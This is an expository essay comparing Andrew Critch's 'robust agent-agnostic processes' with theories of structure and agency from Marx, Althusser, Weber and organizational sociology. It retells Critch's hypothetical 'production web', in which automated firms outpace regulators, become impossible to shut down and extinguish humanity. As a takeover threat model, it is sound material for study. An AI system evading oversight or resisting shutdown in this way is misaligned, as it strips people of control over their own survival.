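# Robust agent-agnostic processes and theories of structure and agency in social science

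## What a robust agent-agnostic process is, and what the dispute over structure and agency is about

A robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, is a process among many agents that tends to play out whichever of them carry out its steps. The agents can be people, firms, governments or pieces of software. The term comes from Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), a post on the forum LessWrong. In it Critch, an AI researcher, described ways that automation could wipe out humanity without any single person, company or machine being the cause. ("Multipolar" refers to a world with several powerful actors instead of one.)

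Social scientists have argued over similar processes since the nineteenth century, and they now usually call the argument structure and agency. Structure is the lasting pattern of roles, rules and resources within which people act. Agency is the capacity of a person, group or machine to depart from what its position requires and so affect what happens. Almost all social scientists accept that both exist, but they disagree about how much each explains and where someone who dislikes an outcome should intervene.

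Critch's first example is a group walking to a restaurant. The walk is robust because if something distracts one walker, the rest keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. It is also agent-agnostic, because the people at the front pick the route and the people behind follow, but who is at the front changes along the way, so the roles of leader and follower do not depend much on who fills them. Critch notes that someone who wants to keep one member away from the restaurant may find it easier to talk the whole group out of going than to detach that one person. Critch suspects that some processes that could lead to human extinction through AI are similar, in that fixing or shutting down a particular AI system or company would not stop them, and might even be harder than changing the structure of society.

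The walk also shows that a process can be robust to one disturbance but not another. The group copes easily with a wandering member, but a closed restaurant would stop it at once. Calling a process robust therefore requires specifying the disturbance, and Critch mostly has in mind interference with individual agents.

### The production web

The post's main illustration is a story in which software firms start selling "management assistants" that read a company's cash flows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can do nearly all of their job. Companies that are slow to automate fall behind, so automation spreads. Highly automated firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities begin trading with one another and with robotic manufacturers, until together they need nothing from companies outside the network. Goods become very cheap,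 and the displaced workers leave with generous retirement packages. Regulators can no longer track the firms once they switch to digital currencies. By the time people agree that the companies no longer serve them, the facilities are too well defended, and too essential to everyone's basic needs, to shut down. The companies use up or ruin farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

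Critch then retells the story with the roles changed. In one version, engineers automate their own work first, and the software for managers comes later. In another, the banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries relax their rules to attract the business, their economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or lose significance. In a much faster version, autonomous organizations bargain in a new digital currency and are covering the Earth with factories by the start of the second year. In every version, automation rises, human control falls, and eventually no humans remain. Critch names competitive pressure to produce as the process behind this sequence.

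Critch wrote every version, so their shared ending is no evidence about real economies, but the retellings do show which details the argument doesn't depend on. One commenter on the post pointed out that it does depend on a large part of the economy always making the most efficient change available. But big firms can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can revolt. Another commenter thought the biggest dangers from AI do come from agency, and that the post draws attention away from them.

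Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, retold the story and broke the loss of control into steps. AI spreads while it is still helping its users. Competition then pushes institutions to automate internally and to prefer automated partners, which close deals faster. People cannot agree on when to slow down or by how much. Once the automated companies buy and sell only among themselves, they have no commercial reason to protect human well-being. The preference for fast partners is important here because it turns many individual decisions to automate into a separate economy.

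Their real-world example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People stepped in afterwards and reversed the damage. The crash is good evidence that serious harm can occur with nobody primarily responsible for it. But agent-agnosticism also requires that a different set of algorithms would have crashed the market too, which the example doesn't establish.

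### Control loops

Critch thinks a process like this probably contains a control loop, meaning feedback that returns the process to its course after a disturbance. A thermostat works this way. When the room cools, the heating comes on and warms it up again. In the production web, the loop runs through costs and sales. Suppose one firm keeps its human managers. Its decisions take longer and its products cost more, so customers and trading partners move to faster rivals. The firm then automates after all, or it shrinks until its choice hardly matters. The strict country that loses business to a lax one is in the same position. If the loop is strong enough, an observer can predict that machines will replace people without knowing which jobs will go first.

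Competition is an unusual control loop, though, because a market, unlike a thermostat, has no target, such as a set level of automation, and no sensor to measure the distance from it. Whoever is faster and cheaper at the moment gains market share. This supports predictions about the direction of automation much better than predictions about its end point, which depends on other, opposing forces.

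Critch advises against treating these processes as agents and insists that some of them are good. A race to the bottom on safety standards among AI companies is a harmful RAAP, because a company that keeps its standards falls behind. As a beneficial example, Critch endorses a proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield for market-like competition to supply regulation, so that oversight keeps pace with the technology. If it worked, competitive pressure would protect people regardless of which regulators were competing.

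### Two explanations of one outcome

If the production web came about, Critch says, it could be explained in two ways. On the agent-focused account, the combined behavior of many agents destroyed humanity; each played a significant part, but none was primarily responsible. On the agent-agnostic account, pressure to increase production set off processes that gradually excluded humans from control and then from existence. Critch holds that the two accounts are compatible, as chemical and biological descriptions of the body are. They suggest different remedies, and Critch wants both. The agent-focused account suggests giving every agent strong preferences against the marginalization and extinction of humans. The agent-agnostic account suggests lowering the competitive pressure and finding more cooperative ways for companies to deal with each other.

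The comparison with chemistry understates the disagreement. Critch also believes that remedies aimed at single agents will not be enough and that technical researchers have neglected other remedies. This amounts to a ranking, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano disputed in a long exchange under the post. Calling the accounts complementary also leaves open whether the agent-agnostic one could stand alone. That question divides methodological individualists, who think every social explanation must run through individuals and their interactions, from holists, who do not.

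Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who gave Critch input on the concept, described it in more sociological terms in a comment on the post. Gilbert used "agent-agnostic" for settings where roles, such as producer and consumer in a market, explain the major decisions better than particular agents do. These decisions produce path-dependent behavior, in which early steps narrow the later ones. To understand them, Gilbert thought it more useful to ask whether there are monopolies, where regulation fits in, whether companies are likely to capture their regulators and whether unions exist than to ask what a particular firm may or may not do. Gilbert expected the most likely path to disaster to be a market failure, which might call for new grounds for antitrust action against AI firms.

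Gilbert's definition concerns which explanation is better, whereas Critch's concerns what would happen if other agents took the steps. The two usually agree, but not always. If a monopolist's owner shuts its only factory on a whim, the monopoly explains why the closure hurt so many people, but the whim explains why it happened.

### Roles and the people in them

A bus route illustrates these terms. Its structure consists of roles, such as driver, passenger and dispatcher; rules, including the timetable and the fare; and resources, like the buses and the depot. The occupants are the people who currently fill the roles, and drivers hand over to one another at the end of a shift without most passengers noticing. But the route continues from one day to the next only because drivers turn up and passengers pay, mostly without thinking about keeping it in existence. A driver who waits for someone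 running to the stop exercises a little agency. If all the drivers start waiting, the buses no longer match the timetable and the company has to rewrite it.

Sewell (1992), in *A Theory of Structure*, defended the word "structure" because it names something real, the tendency of patterns of relations to persist even when the people in them are unaware of the patterns or do not want them to last. But Sewell criticized social scientists for treating structures like the girders of a skyscraper and human action like its outer skin, which turns people into "cleverly programmed automatons" and leaves change to come from outside. Sewell also noted that they disagree about where structure is found. Sociologists tend to contrast hard, material structure with soft culture, while anthropologists usually look for structure in culture itself. The criticism of the girder view matters for RAAPs because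 anyone who explains an outcome by a pressure that acts on whichever agents are present still has to explain how that pressure could weaken.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Social Institutions* describes an institution as, roughly, a structure of differentiated roles with people in them. In one of its examples, the US Senate might have confirmed someone other than Brett Kavanaugh, and the Supreme Court would still have been the Supreme Court. In another, Winston Churchill's personality left some mark on how Britain's wartime government worked. An institution can therefore survive any number of changes of occupant and still do different things under different occupants. A process is agent-agnostic only if its results also stay much the same when the occupants change.

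### Fields

Critch ties RAAPs to sociology with the phrase "mechanisms cause fields, and fields cause RAAPs." "Mechanisms" comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to design rules so that people pursuing their own ends produce the result the designer wants. A field, in Critch's paraphrase of the sociologists, is a social arena in which surrounding processes explain what agents want and do more than freedom or chance does. Applied to the production web, the phrase might mean that the rules of trade create a market, the market makes companies compete, and the competition drives automation. On that reading, someone who wants a different process should redesign the rules.

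Critch cites a 2003 article by John Levi Martin and a 2012 book by Neil Fligstein and Doug McAdam for the concept of a field. The book's opening chapter, *The Gist of It*, describes a field as a mid-sized social order whose members watch and respond to one another. Members share an understanding of what is at stake, who has power and which moves are legitimate, though they need not think the arrangement fair. The some 2,500 four-year colleges in the United States do not ordinarily form one field, because each college measures itself against the few it regards as comparable. If Congress threatened the tax status of them all, they would become a single field for as long as the fight lasted. Fields have incumbents, whom the rules favor, and challengers, who mostly accept the existing order while they wait for a chance to change it. Many fields also have internal bodies, such as trade associations,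 that oversee the rules and tend to protect the incumbents' interests.

Field theorists give the RAAP idea uneven support. Martin (2016), in *Field Theory and Self-Organization*, traces field theory to a picture of "free and largely interchangeable units" that organize themselves, which is close to agent-agnosticism. Fligstein and McAdam instead stress that stability comes from people working very hard to reproduce their local order, and that some people are much better than others at winning cooperation. They discuss Rosa Parks, whom police in Montgomery arrested in 1955 for refusing to give up her bus seat to a white man. Police had arrested countless black people for similar offenses without causing a crisis. This time civil rights leaders saw an opportunity, perhaps because Parks was well connected among them. They persuaded most of the city's black ministers to preach on the arrest and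 called a boycott of the buses. The outcome differed because of who was arrested and what her allies did, even though the position of an arrested passenger had not changed.

In Fligstein and McAdam's account, fields also shape mechanisms, because the powerful members of a field shape its rules. Reformers who try to redesign a market will therefore face opposition from the companies that benefit from the present design.

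### Four claims that can come apart

The RAAP idea joins four claims, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

- Occupants can be swapped: the outcome stays much the same when different agents fill the roles.
- The process survives disturbance.
- A control loop sustains it.
- Changing the structure may be easier than changing the agents.

In a line of people passing buckets of water to a fire, anyone of ordinary strength can stand anywhere, so the occupants are replaceable. But if one of them walks off and nobody steps in, the water stops. A sect built around a charismatic founder can be the reverse case, surviving police raids and bankruptcy for decades and then falling apart when the founder dies. Survival also does not prove that there is a control loop. A charity with a big enough endowment can go on paying grants through a bad year, but nothing corrects for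 the losses, and enough bad years in a row will close it.

The claim about changing the structure matters most to anyone who wants to intervene, and it doesn't follow from the other claims. Talking a group out of a restaurant takes one conversation because everyone is within earshot. The companies and governments in the production web can't settle things that way, and Critch and Russell make their failure to agree on slowing down one of the steps toward disaster. Even if competition were strong and the companies interchangeable, the rules of trade could still be the hardest thing to change. If only three firms in the world could build the management assistant, persuading three boards of directors might well be easier than changing those rules.

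## Marx and structural Marxism: competition compels whoever owns capital

Karl Marx described the factory owners of Victorian England much as Critch describes automated companies. In the preface to *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx wrote that the book treats individuals only as "personifications of economic categories." It presents a capitalist as someone who has to make money grow, whatever else that person may care about. Marx therefore did not hold individual owners responsible for relations that had shaped them.

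The chapter on the working day applies this to overwork. English mills and potteries were wearing out their workers, many of them children. Marx attributed this to free competition, which subjected every owner to "external coercive laws," and not to the individual capitalist's good or ill will. He wrote that the prospect of humanity's "final depopulation" moved capital about as much as the chance that the earth might fall into the sun. He thought owners would carry on even if they foresaw disaster, like speculators who know that a crash is coming and hope it will ruin somebody else.

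Workers were replaceable too. Marx quoted Edward Gibbon Wakefield's 1833 observation that overworked people died off quickly, that others filled their places at once, and that "a frequent change of persons makes no alteration in the scene." But replacing them depended on a steady flow of healthy people from the countryside, and Marx thought the country laborers were starting to die off as well.

### One firm cuts its costs

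Marx illustrated this compulsion with a numerical example. A worker makes 12 articles in a 12-hour day. Materials and other means of production cost 6 pence per article, and the day's labor adds 72 pence of new value, or 6 pence per article, so each article sells for 12 pence. The owner pays the worker 60 pence a day and keeps the remaining 12 pence of new value.

One owner then finds a way to make 24 articles in the same day. The labor in each article is now worth 3 pence instead of 6, so the article costs 9 pence in Marx's accounting. To sell twice as many, the owner must lower the price, but not all the way to 9 pence. Marx supposes 10. The table shows the result for one worker's day, in pence, and adds a rival who keeps the old method.

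| | Articles | Price | Sales | Materials | Wage | Left for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the old method | 12 | 12 | 144 | 72 | 60 | 12 |
| The innovator | 24 | 10 | 240 | 144 | 60 | 36 |
| A rival with the old method | 12 | 10 | 120 | 72 | 60 | −12 |
| Everyone uses the new method | 24 | 9 | 216 | 144 | 60 | 12 |

The innovator's surplus triples while the rival loses money on every worker. The rival could hold out for a while by cutting the wage from 60 pence to 48, or by keeping people at work for 15 hours at the old wage, because each extra hour yields an article worth 4 pence more than its materials. Otherwise the rival has to adopt the new method or close. Once everyone has adopted it, the price falls to 9 pence and each owner is back to a surplus of 12. Only the first owner had to want to get ahead, since the others would adopt the method just to stay in business.

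Buyers have gained, and owners as a class may gain too. If the cheaper goods are ones workers live on, such as food or shirts, a lower wage will buy the same standard of living. In Marx's figures, a fall in the daily wage from 60 pence to 36 raises the owner's surplus from 12 pence to 36. Each owner wanted a temporary lead over rivals, but together they gain a bigger share of the working day.

The example works only if buyers take twice as many articles and rivals can copy the method. The price-cutting doesn't require Marx's labor theory of value, which holds that goods get their value from the labor time needed to make them, so an economist who rejects that theory can still accept the whole table.

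### The drive behind the competition

Critch treats competitive pressure as the process itself, whereas Marx thought competition enforces a drive that already belongs to the nature of capital, the drive to turn money into more money. In the *Grundrisse*, notebooks he filled in 1857 and 1858, he described competition as the way many capitals force this drive on one another. He mocked the idea that free competition liberates individuals, and thought it sets capital free instead.

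This affects the remedy. Critch wants to lower competitive pressure, so on his account a monopoly or a cartel might help. On Marx's account, a monopoly would still have owners who expect a return, and they would still press their workers. Marx is probably right about that, but his case is weaker on how hard they would press, since a monopolist can pass up some profit without losing the business, unlike the rival in the table. Elsewhere in the *Grundrisse*, Marx wrote that capital can exist only as many capitals, which comes close to admitting that the drive is binding only when there are rivals.

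### The potteries petition

The case Marx reports from the Staffordshire potteries seems to fit the theory very well. Children there turned potters' wheels by hand or ran with clay moulds between the workbench and drying rooms heated to 120 degrees Fahrenheit or more. The magazine *Once a Week* reported in September 1863 that the district had eleven thousand young potters, two thousand of whom had started work between the ages of six and ten. Twenty-six firms, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, asked the government for legislation in 1862 or early 1863. They deplored the evils of child labor but wrote that manufacturers could not prevent them by any agreement among themselves. Marx concluded that competition kept manufacturers from voluntarily limiting children's hours.

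The petition supports less than that. *A History of Factory Legislation* (Hutchins and Harrison, 1911) quotes the owners' reason, which is missing from the passage Marx quoted: only a portion of the employers would consent. That fits Marx's theory, because any owner who refused could undercut the rest, but it fits equally well if most owners in the district saw little wrong. The petitioners came from an area with 180 potteries, and one manufacturer later estimated that nineteen in twenty had opposed the law when it was introduced.

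*Once a Week* gave another explanation, that the owners could not control the adult potters whom the children served. These men often missed Monday or Tuesday and then kept the children late for the rest of the week to catch up. They also threatened to quit if steam engines took over the wheels, since that would cost their families the children's wages.

Some owners did act alone. Hutchins and Harrison mention a master at Cobridge who installed a drying stove that no boy had to enter, and potteries in Glasgow and Newcastle where steam power had replaced the children at the wheels, which benefited the owners. Some Birmingham manufacturers introduced a ten-and-a-half-hour day before the law required it.

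The large firms may have had a selfish reason for wanting a law. Marx observed that factory legislation forced owners to spend more on plant and so sped up the decline of small masters. Wedgwood could pay for new stoves more easily than a small workshop could.

A clearer example comes from Blackburn, where the cotton manufacturers agreed to shorten the hours in their mills for a fixed period ending in November 1871. According to Marx, the wealthier ones, who both spun and wove, used the drop in output to expand at the expense of the small employers. The small employers then urged their own workers to agitate for a nine-hour day and promised them money for it. Even after the owners had agreed among themselves to shorten hours, the weaker ones still wanted a law.

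### What the Factory Acts changed

Parliament brought the potteries under the Factory Acts in 1864. The Spectator reported that June that the bill had passed its second reading without a formal vote, although Lord Ingestre intended to oppose putting children in the potteries on half-time. Marx noted that every "impossibility" the manufacturers had complained of disappeared within sixteen months. They learned to press the water out of liquid clay instead of evaporating it, and they built stoves that burned less fuel. Output rose without an increase in costs. Exports in 1865 exceeded the average of the previous three years by £138,628, though the end of the American Civil War probably helped. By 1867 the manufacturer who had counted nineteen opponents in every twenty thought that nineteen in twenty would be unwilling to give up the law.

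This success is a problem for Marx's mechanism. If the new stoves saved fuel, competition should have forced them on every owner years before Parliament did. Marx's answer was roughly that where owners can use up cheap labor without limit, they treat the slightest technical obstacle as a law of nature. That's plausible, but it means competition can keep an industry using a bad method as well as push it toward a better one. Anyone who predicts an outcome from competitive pressure alone has to know which to expect.

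The Acts are about the best historical evidence for Critch's claim that changing the structure may be easier than changing the agents. One law achieved what no agreement among the owners had, but getting an effective law took decades. According to Marx, Parliament passed five labor laws between 1802 and 1833 and voted no money to enforce them. The Act of 1833, which covered textile mills, limited children under 13 to eight hours a day but let employers place those hours anywhere in a 15-hour day. Employers then moved children between shifts in patterns that no inspector could follow. Owners who obeyed the law complained to Parliament about rivals who broke it.

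Parliament tightened the factory rules in 1844, after years of agitation by workers for a ten-hour day. The manufacturers could not openly oppose the workers because they needed them as allies against the Corn Laws, the tariffs on imported grain. Tory landowners, whose rents depended on the tariffs, retaliated against the manufacturers by denouncing abuses in the factories.

So organized people changed the structure, through a state with authority over every firm in the country. Other countries did not have to act at the same time. A British inspector found in 1855 that Prussian factory hands worked at least ten hours a week longer than English ones, yet the English cotton industry had its best year yet in 1860. England had a long lead in machinery, though, so a country without one might have fared worse. The people who enforced the law also mattered. In his preface, Marx wondered whether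 Germany could find anyone as competent and impartial as the English factory inspectors, a concern that seems at odds with his treatment of people as personifications.

### Althusser: people as bearers of positions

Louis Althusser, a French philosopher, built Marx's remark about personification into a general theory. In *Reading Capital* (1965), written with several students, he argued that the relations of production define a set of places, such as owner and wage worker, and that people are only the occupants or "bearers" of those places. He later called history a "process without a subject," meaning that nobody, not even humanity as a whole, is its author.

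Althusser also explained where suitable occupants come from. In a 1970 essay on ideology, he argued that schools, churches and families teach people to experience their places as their own choice, so most play their parts without police forcing them to. Critch's production web has a rough equivalent, since developers tune and train the companies' software to yield productive business practices, so the software suits its role from the start. On either account, replacing an occupant changes little because the replacement has had the same training.

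Critics complained that Althusser's account of why social structures persist made it hard to explain how they change. The historian E. P. Thompson, in *The Poverty of Theory* (1978), accused him of removing human experience and struggle from history. Althusser did call class struggle the motor of history, but it's hard to see how, in his scheme, the bearers of positions would come to fight over them. The ten-hours campaigners, for example, did something their positions did not require.

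### Does it matter who staffs the state?

Ralph Miliband, in *The State in Capitalist Society* (1969), gathered evidence that ministers, senior officials and judges in Western countries came mostly from well-off families and shared the outlook of business owners. Nicos Poulantzas, a Greek political theorist influenced by Althusser, replied in *New Left Review* that the state served capital because of its place in the system, and that its officials' origins were not the important point. He thought the state served capital best when capitalists stayed out of government, because officials could then overrule particular firms for the good of the whole capitalist class. Miliband called Poulantzas's view "structural super-determinism" and objected that it left no real difference between a fascist state and a constitutional one.

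In passing the 1864 Act, Parliament overruled most of the pottery owners, and their industry did better. This seems to fit Poulantzas's view, but inferring that Parliament acted because capital needed it to would explain the law by its usefulness without showing a cause, which Jon Elster later attacked Marxists for doing. Marx's account of 1844 does give causes, and they suggest a position between the two, in which people were far more interchangeable within a class than between classes. Replacing one Tory landowner with another probably wouldn't have changed Parliament's vote, but filling the Tory benches with mill owners might well have.

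Evidence about family background can't settle the dispute, because both men would expect a cabinet of bankers to favor banks. A socialist government is a better test, since it puts different people in charge of the same economy. The sociologist Fred Block argued in 1977 that such a government depends on business confidence. If investors dislike its plans, they stop investing, jobs and tax revenue fall, and ministers retreat whatever they believe. Block's argument supplies a mechanism for Poulantzas's view, and later formal work has examined how strongly that mechanism constrains governments.

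### Mute compulsion and who gains

The Danish philosopher Søren Mau took the title of *Mute Compulsion* (2023) from a phrase in *Capital*. He argues that Marxists have concentrated on violence and ideology, neglecting a third kind of power that works through control of the things people need to live. A worker without land or tools has to find an employer even if nobody threatens or persuades her. Mau distinguishes this relation between classes from competition among firms and among workers, and holds that capital's power needs both.

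Critch's production web includes the competition Marx describes but not the exploitation. Its companies put pressure on one another, and humans lose control more or less together. In Marx's table, a worker adds 72 pence of value and is paid 60, which Marx called exploitation even in a year when no firm is in trouble and no one has broken a contract. Competition constrains owners too, but an owner who loses can become a worker, while a worker who loses has only charity to fall back on. Marx therefore explains who benefits from the process and can be expected to defend it, which the RAAP idea does not.

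### Could capital run without workers or owners?

Marx gave the owner a small role. In the *Grundrisse* the capitalist counts only as "personified capital," and the time he spends buying and selling creates no value. Software could take over his decisions, as it does in the production web, and the process would go on. But a company without human managers can still have human shareholders who collect the profits. In Critch's story the automated companies keep their boards of directors, who are worried and overwhelmed and can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. The story depends on the owners' legal power becoming worthless at some point, and a Marxist would want to know when that happens and who profits until then.

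Workers are harder to remove from Marx's theory. Under the labor theory of value, a machine only transfers its existing value to its products, and only living workers add new value. Marx imagined a carpet manufacturer who spends £3,000 a year on materials and £3,000 on 100 workers, then replaces half of the workers with machinery costing £1,500. Wages fall from half of the capital to a quarter. If every owner kept replacing workers until none remained, surplus value would disappear, however much the machines produced, so capitalism without workers would be a contradiction in terms.

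In *Inhuman Power* (2019), a Marxist study of AI, Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff argued that Marx's reasons for holding that only human labor creates value might not apply to artificial general intelligence, a machine that can learn and do the range of things people can. If such a machine could work in Marx's sense, capital might keep growing without any humans. One difficulty is that Marx's wage worker owns her capacity to work and sells it by the day, whereas a machine that belongs to its employer is in the position of a slave or an ox, and the employer pays for its upkeep instead of wages.

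Giving up the labor theory is simpler. In 1898 the Russian economist Vladimir Dmitriev showed that an imaginary economy in which machines make all the machines could still yield a profit. If ten machines wear out in a year while producing eleven new ones, their owner is 10 percent richer without anyone having worked. This seems to refute the claim that profit must disappear if there are no workers. It does not affect the price-cutting in Marx's table or the question of who owns the machines.

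Marx also worried about demand. Every owner wants to pay his own workers little but hopes other owners will pay theirs well, because those workers buy his goods. Marx wrote in the *Grundrisse* that demand is sufficient as long as producers sell to one another, but too small when the finished product has to be sold to final consumers. Companies that trade only among themselves would reach the same limit unless they kept expanding for its own sake, which Dmitriev's machines could do indefinitely.

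Marx expected people without work to fare worse than those who receive generous retirement packages in Critch's story. A worker lives by selling labor, so one whom no employer needs is a pauper, dependent on alms from other people's income. People with property would be comfortable for much longer and would have reason to keep the automation going. The displaced workers would have strong reason to resist, but less leverage than the mill hands of 1844, who could still stop the mills by refusing to work.

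## Weber and organizational sociology: bureaucracy, the iron cage and why organizations grow alike

Marx traced the pressure on mill owners and their workers to private ownership and competition. Max Weber (1864–1920), a German sociologist, doubted that getting rid of the owners would relieve it. Bureaucracy organized the work both in large private companies and in Prussia's state-run mines and railways. In a 1917 essay that Baehr (2001) discusses in *The "Iron Cage" and the "Shell as Hard as Steel"*, Weber asked whether the state's workers and clerks lived very differently from those in the private companies. He thought the state's employees were, if anything, less free, because they had no rival power to appeal to.

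### Offices and officials

Weber's fullest account of bureaucracy is a chapter of *Economy and Society*, which his wife Marianne published after his death. Sager and Rosser note in *Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021) that the chapter describes an ideal type, a simplified model for comparing real cases, so no actual ministry has to match it.

The chapter, which the collection *The Anthropology of the State* reprints in shortened form, describes a bureaucracy in which rules set out the duties and powers of each office. Higher offices supervise lower ones. Officials qualify through training and exams, work from written files, and follow general rules that a newcomer can learn. They earn a salary and keep their own money apart from the office's. When an official leaves, a superior appoints a successor instead of taking over the work.

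Weber contrasted this with officials who owned their posts. Some tax collectors owed the ruler a fixed sum and kept whatever else they raised, and some army officers bought their commissions well into the nineteenth century. A ruler could not replace such people without taking something that belonged to them. A salaried official owns no part of the office and owes loyalty to its purpose rather than to a lord. Officials therefore became interchangeable only where rulers had enough steady revenue to pay them.

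Weber attributed the spread of bureaucracy to its technical superiority, which he compared to that of machines over handwork. Full-time experts are faster and more consistent than gentlemen who govern in their spare time, and they often cost less even when the gentlemen are unpaid. But England was slow to adopt bureaucracy because its gentlemen already governed fairly well, so the pressure to change depended on how well the old arrangement worked.

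Weber thought an established bureaucracy was "practically indestructible." Officials depend on it for a living and usually can't stop it from below. The public depends on it too, because nobody else has the training to take over and an interruption brings chaos. Weber thought the followers of the anarchist Mikhail Bakunin were naive to think they could end domination by destroying the files, because officials and citizens would still be in the habit of following the rules. Psychologists and sociologists have since tested the persistence of this habit in the laboratory. After a revolt or a military defeat, whoever restores order appeals to the same habit. This resembles a control loop, since the disorder gives nearly everyone a reason to get the bureaucracy working again.

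### How a religious practice became compulsory

In *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1904–1905), Weber asked where the discipline of modern business had come from. Calvinists believed that God had already chosen whom to save and that nobody could change the decision. Their pastors recommended steady work as a remedy for doubt, and believers came to see success in their work as a sign of grace. Since they also disapproved of luxury, they put their profits back into their businesses.

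Weber illustrated what happened next with the textile trade. Merchants who bought cloth from peasant weavers had once worked short days, earned a decent living and got along well with their competitors. Then a young man from one of the merchant families went out to the countryside, chose his weavers carefully and supervised them closely. He cut his prices to sell more. The others had to do the same or go out of business.

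This is the same process as the price-cutting in Marx's table, except that Weber thought a new attitude usually started it, more than new money did. Starting the process took an unusual person, but once it was under way, competition forced everyone, devout or not, to act the same way. Weber wrote, "The Puritan wanted to work in a calling; we are forced to do so." A process can therefore be agent-agnostic in its later stages even if only particular people could have started it.

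The religious origin is the weaker part of the argument. The economist Davide Cantoni found in 2015 that Protestant cities in the German lands grew no faster than Catholic ones between 1300 and 1900. That result doesn't undermine the claim about compulsion, because competing merchants would have had to match a rival's prices whatever the rival's reasons for working hard.

### Cage or shell

The Puritan preacher Richard Baxter wrote that concern for worldly goods should lie on a saint's shoulders like a light cloak. Weber wrote that fate had turned the cloak into a *stahlhartes Gehäuse*. The American sociologist Talcott Parsons translated this as "iron cage" in 1930, and the phrase became one of the best known in social science.

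Baehr argues that "shell as hard as steel" is a more accurate translation than Parsons's "iron cage", because a shell is part of the animal that lives in it, while a prisoner who gets out of a cage is the same person as before. In his reading, Weber feared that capitalism was producing a new kind of person, too comfortable to want anything else. Parsons gave inconsistent accounts of his choice, but he probably had in mind John Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress*. The man in Bunyan's iron cage despairs of salvation, whereas Weber's specialists are very pleased with themselves. In a letter to Baehr, the sociologist Richard Swedberg disagreed, taking the image to be about the suffering of industrial workers.

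The choice between "cage" and "shell" affects the remedy. People who are merely confined will leave if someone lets them out, but people who have adapted to the old order would probably rebuild it because it suits them.

Baehr also points out that Weber never wrote of an "iron cage of bureaucracy." The "iron cage" passage in *The Protestant Ethic* is about the capitalist economy. Attributing the phrase to Weber is a small mistake, though, because in the 1917 essay he did call bureaucracy a "living machine" that was helping to build the shell of a future serfdom.

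### Charisma as a source of change

Weber did not think the shell had to last forever. At the end of *The Protestant Ethic* he allowed that new prophets might arise or old ideals revive. In *Economy and Society* he called the power of such people charisma, meaning authority that rests on followers' belief in a leader's extraordinary qualities. A charismatic leader needs no office, training or salary. Weber wrote that bureaucracy changes people by first changing the conditions they live in, while charisma changes their convictions first and their institutions afterward.

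Charisma is the opposite of agent-agnostic because it depends on one person, but that dependence rarely lasts. Followers want secure positions, and when the leader dies they need a successor. They may look for someone with certain signs, as Tibetan monks do for a new Dalai Lama, or they may attach the leader's gifts to an office that anyone can hold after the proper ceremony. Weber called this change the routinization of charisma. Early Christian priests, for example, had personal authority, while modern priests have authority as officials of a church.

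Weber's account explains how charismatic movements settle into routine better than how they arise. He defined charisma by the belief of followers, so observers can usually identify a charismatic leader only after people have started following. A forecaster could predict that a prophet would upset the existing order, but not whether one would appear.

### Cogs and individuals

Weber called the official a small cog in a machine, so it seems odd that he was also a methodological individualist. In a letter that Van Bouwel quotes in *Dimensions of the Methodological Individualism/Holism Debate*, Weber said he had become a sociologist to put an end to work with collective concepts, and that sociology must start from the actions of individuals.

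The two views fit together because Weber's individualism, as Van Bouwel describes it, was mainly a rule for defining collective concepts. For Weber, "the state" exists as long as enough people are likely to go on behaving in certain ways, such as obeying tax demands, and it does not act by itself. To explain a bureaucracy, a sociologist must say why officials obey, and Weber pointed to their salaries, hopes of promotion, sense of duty and habits. These are typical motives that almost anyone in the job would have, so an explanation can be entirely about individuals without depending on who they are.

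That makes Weber useful to a defender of RAAPs, who can accept that only agents act and still claim that the agents are replaceable. The defender must also name the typical motive at each step. In Critch's production web, for example, the defender has to explain why a manager would install software that will take over the manager's job.

### Organizations that copy one another

Weber thought organizations adopted bureaucracy because it worked better. The American sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) that organizations in the same field also grow alike even when being similar doesn't make them more efficient. They described three mechanisms that cause this.

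- Coercion: a government or a funder requires a certain practice, as when tax law obliges charities to keep standard accounts and hire accountants.
- Imitation: managers who are unsure what works copy an organization that looks successful.
- Professional norms: managers with the same training tend to regard the same methods as proper.

The article describes a public television station that reorganized itself into divisions on the advice of consultants. Its executives doubted that the new structure was more efficient, and some divisions duplicated each other's services. They went ahead because they expected potential corporate sponsors to see the station as more businesslike. DiMaggio and Powell also observed that professional training and selective hiring produce nearly interchangeable managers. Professional training thus has the role that Althusser gave to schools and churches.

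John Meyer and Brian Rowan had already argued, in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), that many formal structures are "myths," or arrangements that people take to be rational whether or not they improve the work. A company may commission economic forecasts that nobody reads or believes, because they reassure investors and protect managers if a plan fails. Schools keep receiving money whether or not their students learn much. To keep up appearances without disrupting the real work, organizations leave a gap between their official structure and what people actually do, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling.

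Conforming can still benefit an organization. Meyer and Rowan note that a large organization that doesn't arrange medical care for its workers may face higher insurance premiums and legal liabilities, and that one with prestigious departments finds it easier to borrow. In 2000, Barry Staw and Lisa Epstein found that large American companies associated with fashionable management techniques performed no better financially than others, but were more admired and paid their chief executives more. A practice can therefore spread because it benefits the person who decides to adopt it, even if it does nothing for shareholders.

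It's difficult to show that imitation caused a practice to spread. Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker studied when American cities adopted civil service rules between 1880 and 1935. Where the state did not require the rules, at first a city's characteristics, such as its size and share of immigrants, predicted whether it would adopt them. Later these characteristics predicted much less, which suggests that cities had begun to adopt the rules because a respectable city was supposed to have them. But late adopters might also have learned from early adopters that the rules worked.

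The theory has limits that its users sometimes forget. In his lecture *The Iron Cage Revisited*, Powell (2023) explained that the theory applies where competition is weak. Under fierce competition, organizations grow alike because the inefficient ones fail. Where competition is weaker, organizations in a well-structured field may still converge if they share a regulator, cannot easily tell what success is, or employ organized professionals. Powell also conceded that the original article did not explain how established practices disappear or what happens when the three mechanisms conflict.

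### Automating because others do

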